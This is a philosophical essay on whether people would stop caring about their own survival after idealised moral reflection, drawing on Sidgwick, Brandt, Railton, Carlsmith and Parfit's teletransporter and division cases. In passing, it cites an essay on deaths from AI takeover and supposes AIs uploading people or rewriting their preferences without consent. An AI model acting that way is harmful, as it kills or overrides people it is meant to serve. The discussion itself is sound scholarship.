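# Would people stop caring about their own survival after long moral reflection?

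## What would it mean to stop caring about one's own survival?

Most people want to go on living, and that wish is a large part of the ordinary explanation of why death is bad for the person who dies. Some theories of well-being do not take people's wishes as they stand, though. On these theories a person's good depends on their idealised preferences, that is, on what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better or had a better character. The idea also has a place in writing on artificial intelligence: coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would have a very powerful AI act on what humanity would want under improvements of roughly this sort. Such theories leave open what the improved preferences would contain. Someone might come to the end of a long course of moral thought and find that it no longer mattered to them whether they in particular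 stayed alive. If most people would end up there, the theories seem to have an awkward consequence, which one can set out as an argument:

1. After long moral reflection, most people would not care, for its own sake, whether they themselves lived.
2. What people would want after such reflection fixes what is good for them, or what others owe them.
3. Therefore the deaths of people now living would be little or no loss.

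The first premise is a prediction about human psychology under unusual conditions, while the second is a moral principle that no psychological finding could establish. Someone can accept either premise without the other. A meditation teacher may expect attachment to oneself to fade with practice, yet still think that killing a neighbour who doesn't meditate would deprive him of something of great value. A philosopher who accepts the moral principle may expect even the most reflective people to want to live.

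The conclusion also goes slightly further than the premises. If reflection makes people more impartial, they would presumably care about one another's lives. Someone's death would then go against everyone else's reflective preferences, even if on reflection that person would have been indifferent to it. To get from "no loss to the one who dies" to "no loss", the argument must also assume that reflective people would be indifferent to the survival of other particular people.

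### Who holds the two premises

No well-known work appears to defend the whole argument, and the prediction has no standard statement. The closest claim is an aside in *My attitude towards death* (2022) by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He considers the view that one survives as whoever is psychologically similar enough to oneself, and expects that really accepting it would make most people more altruistic, as he says it did for the philosopher Derek Parfit. But that concerns one change of belief, and a more altruistic person can still want very much to live. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, offers a guess in the other direction. It suggests that nearly all extrapolated humans might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, the standard example of something worthless that a badly designed AI might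 make from all available matter. The entry gives this as an illustration, without evidence, and leaves unclear whether the extrapolated humans want to live themselves or want humanity not to end that way.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an online essay on how many people would die if AI systems seized power, applies the principle in a footnote defining death. If an AI scans someone's brain without consent and runs it as software, the footnote counts this as death only to the extent that the person would not be fine with it on reflection. Whether the person has died therefore depends on a hypothetical attitude. This is a narrow use of the principle, because an upload leaves somebody to carry on. The footnote also counts it as death if an AI gives a person wildly different preferences without informed consent, so an AI could not avoid the charge of killing people by first making them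 indifferent to it.

The argument's importance depends on how much weight one gives to present people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) focuses on the interests of existing people and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In its models, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The comparison assumes, however, that the patients have a great deal to gain by living longer. If they would not, on reflection, mind dying, a catastrophe would be less bad for them, but the years gained from successful surgery would also be worth less to them. The argument therefore does not straightforwardly justify taking risks with people's lives.

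### Five attitudes

Much of the prediction's plausibility comes from confusing several different attitudes. Fear of death is an emotion, often with bodily symptoms. A felt urge to live is a drive, and it can move someone who has no view about whether life is worth living. A considered judgement that one's life is worth continuing is a belief about value. "Concern for one's own survival", as used throughout this report, means the wish to go on living oneself, and not merely for somebody to go on living. Concern for humanity's survival is about the species rather than oneself.

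Ngo says that fearing death and loving life feel very distinct to him. The readers who replied to *My attitude towards death* differ even more than his distinction suggests. One says he loses sensation in his fingers and toes when he thinks about endless oblivion. Another would prefer not to die, but feels no anxiety about the years running out and thinks it is a misuse of the word to call that preference fear.

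Scheffler (2024) argues in his Tanner lectures that it matters to us in its own right that humanity goes on after we die. Cholbi (2015) infers from this that we value more than our own experiences, since we won't experience anything that happens after our deaths. Some people don't share this concern. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites David Benatar's claim that it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people.

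Five attitudes make ten pairs, and each pair can come apart.

| Pair | A case |
|---|---|
| Fear of death; urge to live | A depressed woman dreads oblivion at night and feels nothing drawing her into the next day. |
| Fear of death; judgement that life is worth continuing | A man in pain that no drug relieves has concluded that his life is not worth continuing, and dying still terrifies him. |
| Fear of death; concern for this life | The reader of Ngo's essay who would prefer not to die feels no anxiety at the prospect. |
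| Fear of death; concern for humanity | A campaigner against nuclear weapons is calm about her own death and has given thirty years to preventing everyone else's. |
| Urge to live; judgement that life is worth continuing | A patient refuses further treatment after careful thought, then fights for air when his breathing fails. |
| Urge to live; concern for this life | A widower has lost all appetite for living but takes his heart pills, because he wants to be there when the numbness lifts. |
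| Urge to live; concern for humanity | A man with an enormous zest for life would not care if the human race ended a week after his funeral. |
| Judgement that life is worth continuing; concern for this life | A strict utilitarian thinks her life well worth continuing and would not mind if an equally happy new person took her place. |
| Judgement that life is worth continuing; concern for humanity | A reader persuaded by Benatar wants no more births and thinks his own life, now that he has it, worth finishing. |
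| Concern for this life; concern for humanity | A very old astronomer no longer minds whether he sees another year. News that nobody would be born after him would appal him. |

The prediction is about concern for this particular life, and evidence about the other four attitudes bears on it only indirectly. These attitudes can change independently in one person, as a reply to Ngo shows. As a teenager, its author worried that his self might not survive a night's sleep. Thought experiments about personal identity, together with meditation, later made him less concerned with whether the self is continuous, and he stopped worrying about sleep. He still wants the person he is to go on existing, much as he wants this for other people he likes. Reflection removed a fear but not his wish to live, though one man's report about himself proves nothing about most people.

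### What the concern is for

People care about something finally if they value it for its own sake, and instrumentally if they value it for what it brings about. A mother who wants to live until her daughter is grown can find out which kind of concern she has by imagining that a guardian would certainly do as well and that her daughter would not grieve. If she then no longer minds dying, her concern was instrumental. Most people's concern is probably mixed. Another person who replied to Ngo lists what he fears about death, including his partner's loss of support and the future experiences he would miss. His partner might find support elsewhere, but nobody else can have his experiences for him.

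Final concern for survival differs from a concern to be biologically alive. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) remarks that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling immediately into a coma that ends in death twenty years later, with no awakening in between. He also notes that people find the idea of being frozen and later revived attractive, so the conscious life they want need not be continuous. Someone who concludes on reflection that mere organic survival is worth nothing to them therefore doesn't confirm the prediction that people would stop caring about their own survival. Nearly everyone already holds that view, and the person may want twenty more conscious years as much as before.

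In his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case, Bernard Williams distinguished between conditional and categorical desires. A conditional desire, such as wanting water or a dry bed, assumes that one will be alive, so it gives no reason to stay alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, does give such a reason. Williams applied the distinction to Elina Makropulos, a character who has lived for some three hundred years with the help of an elixir and has run out of categorical desires. She refuses another dose and dies. On Williams's view, as Hauskeller summarises it in *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021), death is an evil while we still have something to live for, but a radically extended life would at some point leave us indifferent to the world and to ourselves. Hauskeller adds that most critics have rejected the argument.

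Even if Williams was right, Makropulos is a poor model for the prediction. She becomes indifferent to her own survival by living too long, and she stops caring about everything else too. The prediction is about someone who has thought hard about morality and may care about the world more than ever. Such a person can still have categorical desires, because these need not be about oneself. A malaria researcher who wants the disease gone has a reason to stay alive as long as the work depends on her. If a colleague could finish it equally well, she would lose that reason, but she would still have a reason to live if she wanted to finish the work herself. More exactly, then, the prediction is that after long moral reflection, people's only remaining categorical desires would be ones that someone else could fulfill just as well.

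### Caring less, not caring, and wanting to die

Suppose that a man would now save himself over as many as ten strangers, and that after years of moral reflection he values his own life exactly as much as a stranger's. He has become impartial but not indifferent, since a stranger's life matters to him and his own now matters just as much. He may not even care less about living than he did before, because his concern for strangers could have grown tenfold while his concern for himself stayed the same. Similarly, Scheffler defends the claim that the coming into existence of people we do not know matters more to us than our own survival, but the two could both matter enormously. The argument works only if people's concern for their own survival falls close to zero, and most of what one hears about reflective people (that they are less selfish, that they are more at peace) shows at most that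 they care less about it.

Being indifferent to one's own survival is also different from wanting to die. On a simple preference theory, death would be a gain for someone who wants to die, because it would satisfy a preference. An indifferent person would give up nothing to stay alive and nothing to be dead. They may still strongly object to a painful death, to one that leaves their children in distress, or to someone else deciding whether they die without asking them. The two halves of the second premise can therefore lead to different conclusions, since even if death would be no loss to an indifferent person, others might still owe it to them not to cause it.

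One standard objection to the simplest preference theory of well-being, which the philosophers Greaves and Lederman list, is that some preferences, such as those that lead people to give to charity, are for things that do not seem to benefit the person who has them. A preference about one's own survival could be like that. If a woman stops minding her death because she now thinks only about the needs of others, more life might still do her good.

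### What counts as reflection

"Long moral reflection" covers several activities. A person may learn facts, such as what dying is usually like or what happens in the brain when memories fade. They may also look for inconsistencies among their attitudes. Many people dread the time after their death but are untroubled by the equally long time before their birth. One way to become consistent is to drop the dread. Another is to justify the difference, as one of the replies to Ngo does by arguing that no one can control the past, while the future feels as if it could be within reach. A person may also consider moral arguments for giving other people's interests more weight. Finally, some practices, such as meditation and taking psychedelic drugs, may change what a person wants without giving them a reason for the change.

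Practices of this last sort raise a problem that learning facts does not. *Choosing for changing selves I* illustrates it with a person who is deciding whether to become a parent and expects parenthood to change their values. Should they decide by the values they have now, the ones they will have later, or something else? A father's delight in his children does not show that he was mistaken when he preferred to have none. Likewise, if ten years of meditation would leave a woman content to die, her later contentment would not show that she was mistaken to want to live when she began.

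Ngo sees the same difficulty in people who had a long-term fear of death and then got rid of it, usually by changing their conception of personal identity. He asks whether this change is more like an empirical update or a shift in values, though he grants that the two aren't sharply distinct. He finds the implications of both a bit weird. If it is an update, a great many people are mistaken to fear death. If it is a shift in values, death is really bad by some people's values and mostly fine by the values of others who may otherwise be psychologically similar.

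The question matters because different parts of the list support the two premises. Idealised preferences have a claim to authority over actual ones chiefly where idealisation corrects errors, and learning facts and becoming more consistent do this most clearly. But indifference to one's own survival is easiest to imagine as the result of a demanding moral argument or years of a practice such as meditation. An argument that relied on meditation for its first premise and on the correction of errors for its second would be using the word "reflection" in two senses, so no conclusion about anyone's death would follow from it.

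## What are idealised preferences?

People sometimes want things only because they do not know what those things are like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things they would enjoy. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, yet would love it if they tried it. If doing well were only a matter of getting what one wants, the marriage and the petrol would be good for these people and the pineapple would not.

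Philosophers who want to keep the link between people's good and their desires have therefore mostly turned to idealised preferences. These are the preferences a person would have after specified steps that improve their knowledge, reasoning or character. The steps are called the idealisation procedure, and the hypothetical person who results is called the idealised self. The theories discussed here are subjectivist, which means they hold that the idealised desire makes a thing good for the person, and is not just evidence that it is good, as a doctor's opinion is evidence about a patient's health.

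The mistake about the petrol is easy to correct because the man wanted gin all along and only needs to know where it is. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists harder cases. One man plans to buy a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. A traveller prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Someone else sadistically wants to see a colleague fail, but would rather not have that wish. These people's ends have to change, not just their beliefs about the means, and different procedures will change those ends differently. This matters for survival because anyone who wants to live for her own sake has living as an end.

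A healthy woman of forty wants to live for her own sake. She has a sister she is close to, a few friends and a job she likes, but she would still want the next forty years even if she were guaranteed that the people and the work would do just as well without her. She wrongly believes that dying is always agony, and she pictures being dead as lying awake in the dark. She also dreads anything to do with illness because of a frightening hospital stay when she was six. Each of the main accounts of idealisation would change something about her.

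### What each account would change

Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874) gives the oldest account. It defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek on the whole if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Under these conditions, the woman would foresee her middle age and old age, including the bereavements and bad knees. She would also know that being dead is not like lying in the dark, so her terror would shrink. She would lose her wish to live only if the years ahead were much worse than she supposes.

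Sidgwick remarked that some kinds of conduct change what people tend to desire, so that a man may come to prefer his lesser good and live until death as a "contented pig". He therefore included the word "now" in the definition, so that it covers what people would desire at present with all the consequences in view, not what they would desire after the consequences had changed them. If ten years in a monastery would leave the woman content to die, her good depends on what she would want today if she foresaw that contentment, and she may well recoil from it. Sidgwick thought this notion too elaborate to be what people ordinarily mean by someone's good.

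In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt replaced foresight with cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process. The information is whatever logic and the available evidence support, and the process excludes praise, blame and persuasion. According to Adrian Piper's *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, its main targets are idiosyncratic childhood associations and reactions that a person has generalised too far. The woman's dread of illness, for example, would probably fade if she reminded herself often enough that most visits to hospital are dull and end with going home.

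Brandt gives no reason to expect her wish to live to fade too, because no fact she could repeat to herself contradicts it. But his standard is psychological. In a passage Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he counts a desire as irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". Piper objects that this separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones but doesn't explain the difference between rational and irrational desires. The objection has some force here. If the woman recited mortality statistics every evening for a year, her wish to live might weaken from tedium, while another woman who recited the same statistics might keep hers.

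In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton held that a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he contemplated his present situation fully and vividly informed and free of errors in reasoning. On this view, the advice model, what counts is what the idealised self would want for the actual person rather than for itself. These wants can differ because the two are in different positions. A fully informed woman would have no wish to look anything up, for example, but the actual woman may still benefit from a library.

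On the advice model, if the woman's idealised self no longer cared about her own survival, it would not immediately follow that survival is not good for the actual woman. Her idealised self might still advise her to live, much as a retired boxer who no longer wants to fight can advise a young boxer to take his next match. Nothing in Railton's list of improvements makes the idealised self impartial, either. He requires her to be fully instrumentally rational, which means that she chooses good means to her ends, and staying alive is one of those ends.

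Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, restricts the model further. My informed self can only want me to have desires that would not be irrational for me to have and that I could acquire in some rational way. Its recommendations are therefore limited by the information it could reliably convey to me. If the woman's idealised self had become indifferent to survival through an experience that no description could convey, then on Shemmer's version that self could not reasonably want the actual woman to become indifferent too.

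David Lewis's 1989 dispositional theory of value relies on desires about desires. Lewis holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, and that to value a thing is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes desires them without valuing them. As Sobel notes, Lewis requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. So the woman has to imagine forty more years of life as fully as she can and then consider whether she would want to want them. She probably would. But if she admires an aunt who has grown serene about death, imagining that serenity from the inside might make her prefer to be rid of her wish to live. She would then still wish to live but no longer value her survival. Lewis's account easily accommodates an ideal of detachment, because such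 an ideal is itself a desire about one's desires.

Lewis left room for people to differ in what they would value under these conditions, but Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) does not. Smith held that what a person has reason to do in certain circumstances is what she would want herself to do there if she were fully rational. He also held that anyone who talks about reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about those circumstances. A fully rational person has the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. Smith's theory is about reasons for action, not about what is good for a person. Coherent extrapolated volition also involves agreement, but among the wishes of humanity as a group.

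Smith's demand for unity could count against the woman's wish to go on living. She wants lives in general to go well, and her extra interest in her own life may seem not to fit with that. Yet she could unify her desires just as well by adopting a general desire that people each look after their own lives, which would cover her wish and everybody else's. Convergence does not decide between giving up the wish and generalising it, because a million fully rational people might all agree that each person should want their own life to continue, even though each of them would then want a different life to continue. But if fully rational people would disagree about survival, Smith would have to say that there is no fact about whether the woman has a reason to go on living, whereas Railton could say that living on is good for some people and not for others.

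None of these five philosophers builds impartiality into the definition of the procedure. Roderick Firth did, but in a 1952 paper about the meaning of moral judgements. He proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is consistent, dispassionate and disinterested. By "disinterested" Firth meant having no interest in any particular person or thing as such. The woman's wish to survive simply because the life is her own is such an interest, so the observer lacks it by definition. The observer may still approve of her swimming for the shore. Anyone who supports the prediction by treating the idealised self as an ideal observer has assumed what they set out to show. They also need a separate argument that the woman's own good depends on the preferences of somebody so unlike her.

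### Can one self know every life?

The wish to live has survived these procedures fairly well so far, but only on the assumption that each procedure has a definite result. Velleman (1988) doubted that Brandt's does. Brandt wanted people to represent facts in an ideally vivid way, but the same fact can be represented in many ways, which move people differently, and none of them is plainly the ideal one. The woman probably has about forty years left. On a chart of human history, forty years would be too short to show, and if she looks at the chart for long, her death may seem trivial. She could just as accurately represent those years as more than fourteen thousand mornings, and then she may want every one of them.

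Sobel's 2009 paper suggests a reply. According to Sobel, we give the idealised self information so that she knows what an option would be like for the person whose life it is. If so, the mornings are a better representation than the chart, because the woman would live through them. This narrows the choice a good deal but still leaves more than one representation, since one can imagine the same morning by dwelling on the light or on the commute.

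It is hard to know what even one life would be like, and full-information theories seem to require this knowledge of every life open to a person. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) begins with choices between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business, where each option would lead people to love and hate different things. A review of the paper in BEARS, Brown University's electronic article review service, contrasts such choices with choosing an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change one's tastes, but someone deciding whether to become responsive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to have. According to the review, a normal person cannot fully appreciate either life without the sensibilities that go with it.

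Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* had reached a similar conclusion in 1994. In one of its examples, an idealised self who had lived through many possible first kisses could not experience the next one as someone who had never kissed anyone would, so she would not know what it would be like for the actual person. One could make her forget each life before she tried the next and then give her back all the memories at once, but it is hard to see why a person who remembered so many lives would view each of them as the person living it does. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limits idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

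Perhaps the best answer comes from a reader's comment on *Against Utilitarianism*, a summary of the 1994 paper on the forum LessWrong. The comment compares well-being to baldness. A good definition of baldness leaves it undecided whether some people are bald, and a good theory of well-being may likewise leave it undecided which of two lives is better when informed versions of a person disagree. This could reassure the woman, who would not need to rank life in a convent against life on a trading floor. If every version of her who had lived either life would prefer it to dying at forty, survival is better for her however the two lives rank. But the versions may also disagree about survival. She might regard her own death as a small matter after thirty years of contemplation and as an outrage after thirty years of trading, and there is no version of her without a history who could judge between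 the two views.

Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, although people can have ideals that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a personal ideal is itself part of what motivates someone, so an informed self would take account of it. If Beaulieu is right, much depends on what the woman already admires at forty. Information might strengthen an ideal of selflessness she already has and weaken her wish to live, but it is less clear where her idealised self would get such an ideal if she had none.

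Loeb (1995) attributes the appeal of full-information theories to their combining Hume's thought that reason can directly criticise only beliefs with Kant's thought that some motivations are still irrational. Since motivations depend causally on beliefs, a full-information theorist can criticise a motivation by criticising the beliefs behind it. Loeb thinks this reasoning assumes that the cognitive and motivational sides of a person are separate and importantly different. According to Sobel, Loeb was also among the critics who could not see how to give anyone an accurate forecast of every possible option.

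A further difficulty is that information can change a motivation without exposing anything wrong with it. If the woman were vividly aware of every death now taking place in the world, she might go numb and stop caring about her own death along with everything else. Learning more would have removed her wish to live without correcting any error. A defender can answer that the idealised self needs only the information that bears on the option in front of her. Williams asked for even less, only that a person have no false beliefs. Modest procedures like these make the idealised self much more like the actual woman and less likely to be indifferent to her own death.

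### Choosing a procedure

David Enoch makes a more basic complaint in "Why Idealize?" (2005). He considers someone who makes a watch more reliable by charging its battery. This makes sense because there is a right time for the watch to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, nobody would have that reason to charge it. Subjectivists hold that desires make things good, so they seem to have no similar reason to improve the desires first. Enoch thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. Actual desires are the natural ones for them to rely on, but give hopeless answers in cases like the glass of petrol. Idealised desires give better answers, but the only good reason to rely on them is that there is a right answer that doesn't depend on desires. Enoch concedes that his argument does not damage those who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value.

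Sobel replies that there is something to measure, namely what the option would be like. Testers who want to find out which ice cream someone likes best might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure that she is equally hungry each time. They can do this double-blind, with no idea which flavour ought to win, because they are only trying to let her taste the ice cream as it is. Similarly, someone who wants a marriage but has a false idea of it wants the marriage she imagines and, in a sense, does not want the real one. Sobel also denies that subjectivists have any special reason to favour actual desires. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the answer might give her desires that were not truly hers.

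Enoch defended his position in a reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ. He argues that subjectivism does require idealised attitudes at its core, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Sobel's reply is good, but it justifies only some idealisations. It justifies giving the woman a truer idea of what she wants, but not making her calmer or more impartial, unless that helps her to see what more life would be like. On this rationale, a procedure could properly remove her wish to live only by showing her that further life is not what she thinks it is. Survival is also an odd case for an accurate forecast, because forty more years would contain experiences to forecast and being dead would not. The forecast would correct her picture of death as lying awake in the dark, but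 it could not show her that being dead is more pleasant than she had thought.

Carlsmith is sympathetic to idealisation but doubts that anyone can single out the right procedure. He imagines a robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a slot in its software. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that the goal in the slot had not changed, but they would not need to idealise, because they could read the slot to find out what the robot valued. People have no such slot, only a jumble of beliefs, wants and habits of thought. The procedure is supposed to turn that jumble into definite values, so nobody can test it by checking whether it leaves those values unchanged.

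Full information is the most plausible candidate for a procedure that everyone should accept whatever their attitudes. But Carlsmith argues that if people cannot learn what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, they cannot learn it from all of them either. The woman could be fully informed and still have to decide between her wish to live and a wish to be less concerned with herself. The informed self might also be hard to recognise. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who would fill the world with intricate patterns of light. This version is fairly sure that the patterns are not conscious, and can explain their appeal only by comparing them to abstract jazz. Carlsmith cannot tell whether this creature sees something precious or has gone badly wrong.

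The woman could follow her own views about how to reflect. She may trust long arguments with friends and distrust silent retreats, or she may be torn between the two. But her view about method is only one of her attitudes, and it is not obvious why it should overrule the others. If she learned that her favourite method would leave her indifferent to her own life, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed. Letting her use whichever method she would choose once idealised would be circular. Requiring only that she approve of the method after going through it avoids the circularity, but that test is far too easy to pass. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

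### Two orders of reflection

Even a fixed procedure may be path dependent, leading the same person to different idealised preferences depending on the order in which she considers things. Carlsmith notes that ordinary values often form this way. For example, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians. The wish to live could also depend on the order of reflection, even if nobody makes an obvious mistake.

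Suppose the woman of forty spends a year thinking through each of two ideas. The first is the principle that if two lives are alike in all their qualities, there is no reason to care more about one than the other, and that being hers is not one of a life's qualities. The second is about attachment. She would not accept a replacement for her sister, however similar, so it seems that one can rightly care about a particular person even if that person has no quality that others lack. Both ideas seem plausible to her at first, but they conflict.

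The person reflecting follows a sensible enough rule for resolving conflicts. When a plausible idea conflicts with attitudes she has never examined, she favours the idea. When it conflicts with conclusions she has already reached by reflection, she gives up whatever lets her keep the most of those conclusions.

If she begins with attachment, she spends the first year thinking about her sister and concludes that it is right to care about her in particular. She then sees that her wish to go on living is much like caring about her sister, and concludes that it needs no further justification either. When she comes to the principle in the second year, accepting it would mean giving up both conclusions, so she decides that it applies to hospital managers allocating beds and not to everything a person cares about. She ends up wanting to live as much as before, and with more confidence.

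If she instead begins with the principle, nothing she has examined conflicts with it, so she accepts it. She applies it to herself and concludes that her special concern for her own life has no basis, and over the months the concern fades. In the second year she thinks about her sister. The idea about attachment now conflicts with two conclusions, so she keeps those and looks for another explanation of why she would refuse a replacement for her sister. She decides that such loyalty is a useful habit because families would fall apart without it. By the end she would not mind dying if an equally good life replaced hers.

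In both cases she has heard the same arguments and knows the same facts, and her views are consistent. She can also explain why the other order would have misled her. If she began with attachment, she thinks she would otherwise have accepted an over-general principle before she had anything to test it against. If she began with the principle, she thinks she would otherwise have spent a year making excuses for self-love. Knowing both results in advance would not settle which order to follow. Carlsmith makes a similar point about an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. Even if the forecast is perfectly accurate, he may not know whether the novel would corrupt him or enlighten him.

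One could fairly object that her rule favours whichever idea comes first, and that she would do better to weigh both at once. The order would then not matter, but the procedure would have to specify how much the simplicity of a principle counts against the strength of an attachment. Physicists can find out which habits of reasoning tend to lead to true results, but subjectivists cannot apply those habits to questions of value without further argument. On their view, there is no independent truth about the woman's good that the habits could lead to.

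Carlsmith suggests that a defender of idealisation might hope that different procedures converge, or might tolerate it if they don't. His possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them want to eat bricks or fill the universe with helium, and he can still be guided by what they agree on. The woman can likewise be fairly sure that no reasonable order of reflection would leave her wanting a painful death at forty. But the two orders lead her to different conclusions about whether to care about her own survival. On the tolerant view, it would be indeterminate whether living on is good for her for its own sake, which is a much weaker claim than that it is not. Carlsmith himself leans towards a different view, that people must choose which of their hypothetical selves to listen to, and that they partly create their own values by choosing. The woman would then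 have to decide at forty which order of reflection to trust, if either.

Path dependence also makes the prediction about reflection ambiguous. It could mean that most people would stop caring about their own survival whichever reasonable route their reflection took, or only that each of them would stop caring by some route. The weaker claim may well be true of a great many people, but it doesn't show what is good for them, because the same people might end up wanting very much to live if they reflected by another route. The stronger claim would support the argument, provided that idealised preferences have the authority the argument needs. But anyone defending the stronger claim would have to explain why the woman could not reasonably have started with her sister.

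## Does survival matter less if there is no deep self?

The woman of forty could reach either conclusion because both ideas she considered were about what to value, and she had no neutral reason to consider one before the other. But if her wish to go on living rested on a factual mistake about what she is, any careful reflection should eventually expose the mistake, and the wish would weaken whichever idea she considered first.

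Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the best-known argument of this kind. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's existence consists only in a body and connected mental and physical events. There is no further self, such as a soul.
2. If one person divided into two, neither of the resulting people would be that person, yet dividing would be about as good as ordinary survival.
3. What matters in survival is therefore relation R, the psychological links between someone now and someone later. Personal identity matters, at most, mainly because it normally comes with relation R.
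4. Death breaks the closest of these links and leaves some looser ones. It is therefore less bad than it seems to people who believe in a further self.

The first claim is reductionism about persons. Most of the discussion of survival in *Reasons and Persons* defends the first three claims, and only a few pages address the last.

### The teletransporter and the surgeon

Parfit imagines a traveller on Earth whose cells are all recorded by a scanner that destroys his brain and body in the process. A machine on Mars uses the record to build a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers the traveller's life, has his character and intends to finish the book he was writing. Some people think the traveller has reached Mars by a fast route, and others think he has died and left a double. In a second version, the scanner spares the traveller but damages his heart, leaving him only a few days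 to live. The replica promises him by television to look after his wife and children and finish the book, but this consoles him only a little. Parfit still maintains that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

The replica inherits mostly psychological connectedness. A later person is connected with an earlier one if she remembers the earlier one's experiences, carries out an intention the earlier one formed, or still has one of the earlier one's beliefs or desires. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many of these links as hold over a day in nearly every actual life. Overlapping chains of strong connectedness make up psychological continuity. A woman of forty remembers little of being six, so she has few direct connections with her six-year-old self. But she is continuous with that girl, because on each day in between she remembered much of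 the day before. Relation R covers connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, and Parfit thinks any cause is the right kind.

Bernard Williams's paper "The Self and the Future" (1970) casts doubt on whether people's concern for themselves follows relation R. Williams first imagines an operation that swaps the memories and characters of two people, A and B. The experimenter announces beforehand that he will then give one body a large sum of money and torture the other. If A chooses selfishly, he seems wise to ask that B's body get the money, since his memories are going there. Williams then tells a story about one person, who learns that he will be tortured after his memories are replaced with someone else's. In Parfit's retelling, the victim is already in agony while a surgeon flips the switches that give him the memories and character of Napoleon. None of this seems to give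 him a reason to dread the pain less. Yet the second story is just one half of the first, with the other person left out.

Parfit replies by breaking the stories into small steps. At one end of his longest series, surgeons do nothing to a person, and she plainly survives. At the other, they destroy her brain and body and build a replica of somebody else out of new matter, and she plainly does not. In between, they replace more and more of her cells and change more and more of her memories and character. Either there is an exact point at which a few more cells and one more small change of character would kill her, although nobody could ever find it, or the question whether she survives has no answer in the middle of the series. Parfit accepts the second possibility. He compares the question to asking whether the French Socialist Party, which split in 1881, survived as one of the two new parties.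 Someone who knows all about the split and still asks this is only asking how to describe it.

A soul would supply an exact point at which survival ends, but Parfit sees no evidence that people have souls. For all anyone could tell, one soul might pass its memories on to the next. People who don't believe in souls can still believe in a hidden boundary, since some philosophers think that even words like "heap" and "bald" have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. But it would be strange to care very much about a boundary if changing a handful of cells could be enough to cross it.

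Parfit thinks that the brain deserves special concern only because it carries relation R. On his view, once the surgeon has destroyed every psychological link between the man and the Napoleon he becomes, the man has no self-interested reason to dread what that brain will feel. Many people will not believe this. If they are right, the continued working of the same brain matters even without relation R. This would be an objection to Parfit, but it would not show that survival is unimportant, because ordinary death stops the brain too.

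### One person into two

Parfit's division case starts from facts about real patients. Some people have survived after a stroke or an injury disabled one hemisphere of their brain, and surgeons have treated epilepsy by cutting the connection between the hemispheres, which seems to leave two separate streams of consciousness. Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Both people who wake up remember his life and have his character.

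He would have survived if just one of the transplants had worked. But he cannot be the same person as both of the men who wake up, because they are two people, who could live on opposite sides of the world. And there is no reason to think he is one of them rather than the other. Parfit concludes that the best description is that he is neither. But Parfit can't believe that this is as bad as dying, and asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" Someone who dreads division as a kind of death is like someone who thinks that taking a drug to double his years of life would be death. The only difference is that in division the extra years run side by side.

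Parfit puts the point as a sum:

personal identity = relation R + uniqueness

Uniqueness here means that relation R holds between the person now and only one person later. A second successor makes no difference to what the first inherits, so uniqueness can add only a little to the value of relation R. That little is practical. Two successors could not both usefully write the same book, and the woman who loved the original man could not give both her undivided attention. But if he had wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, each successor could pursue one of those careers.

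David Lewis proposed that two people shared the body from the start, so nobody stops existing when it divides. Parfit thinks this distorts the idea of a person too much. Neither of them thinks the patient should dread the operation as he would dread dying, so their disagreement matters little here.

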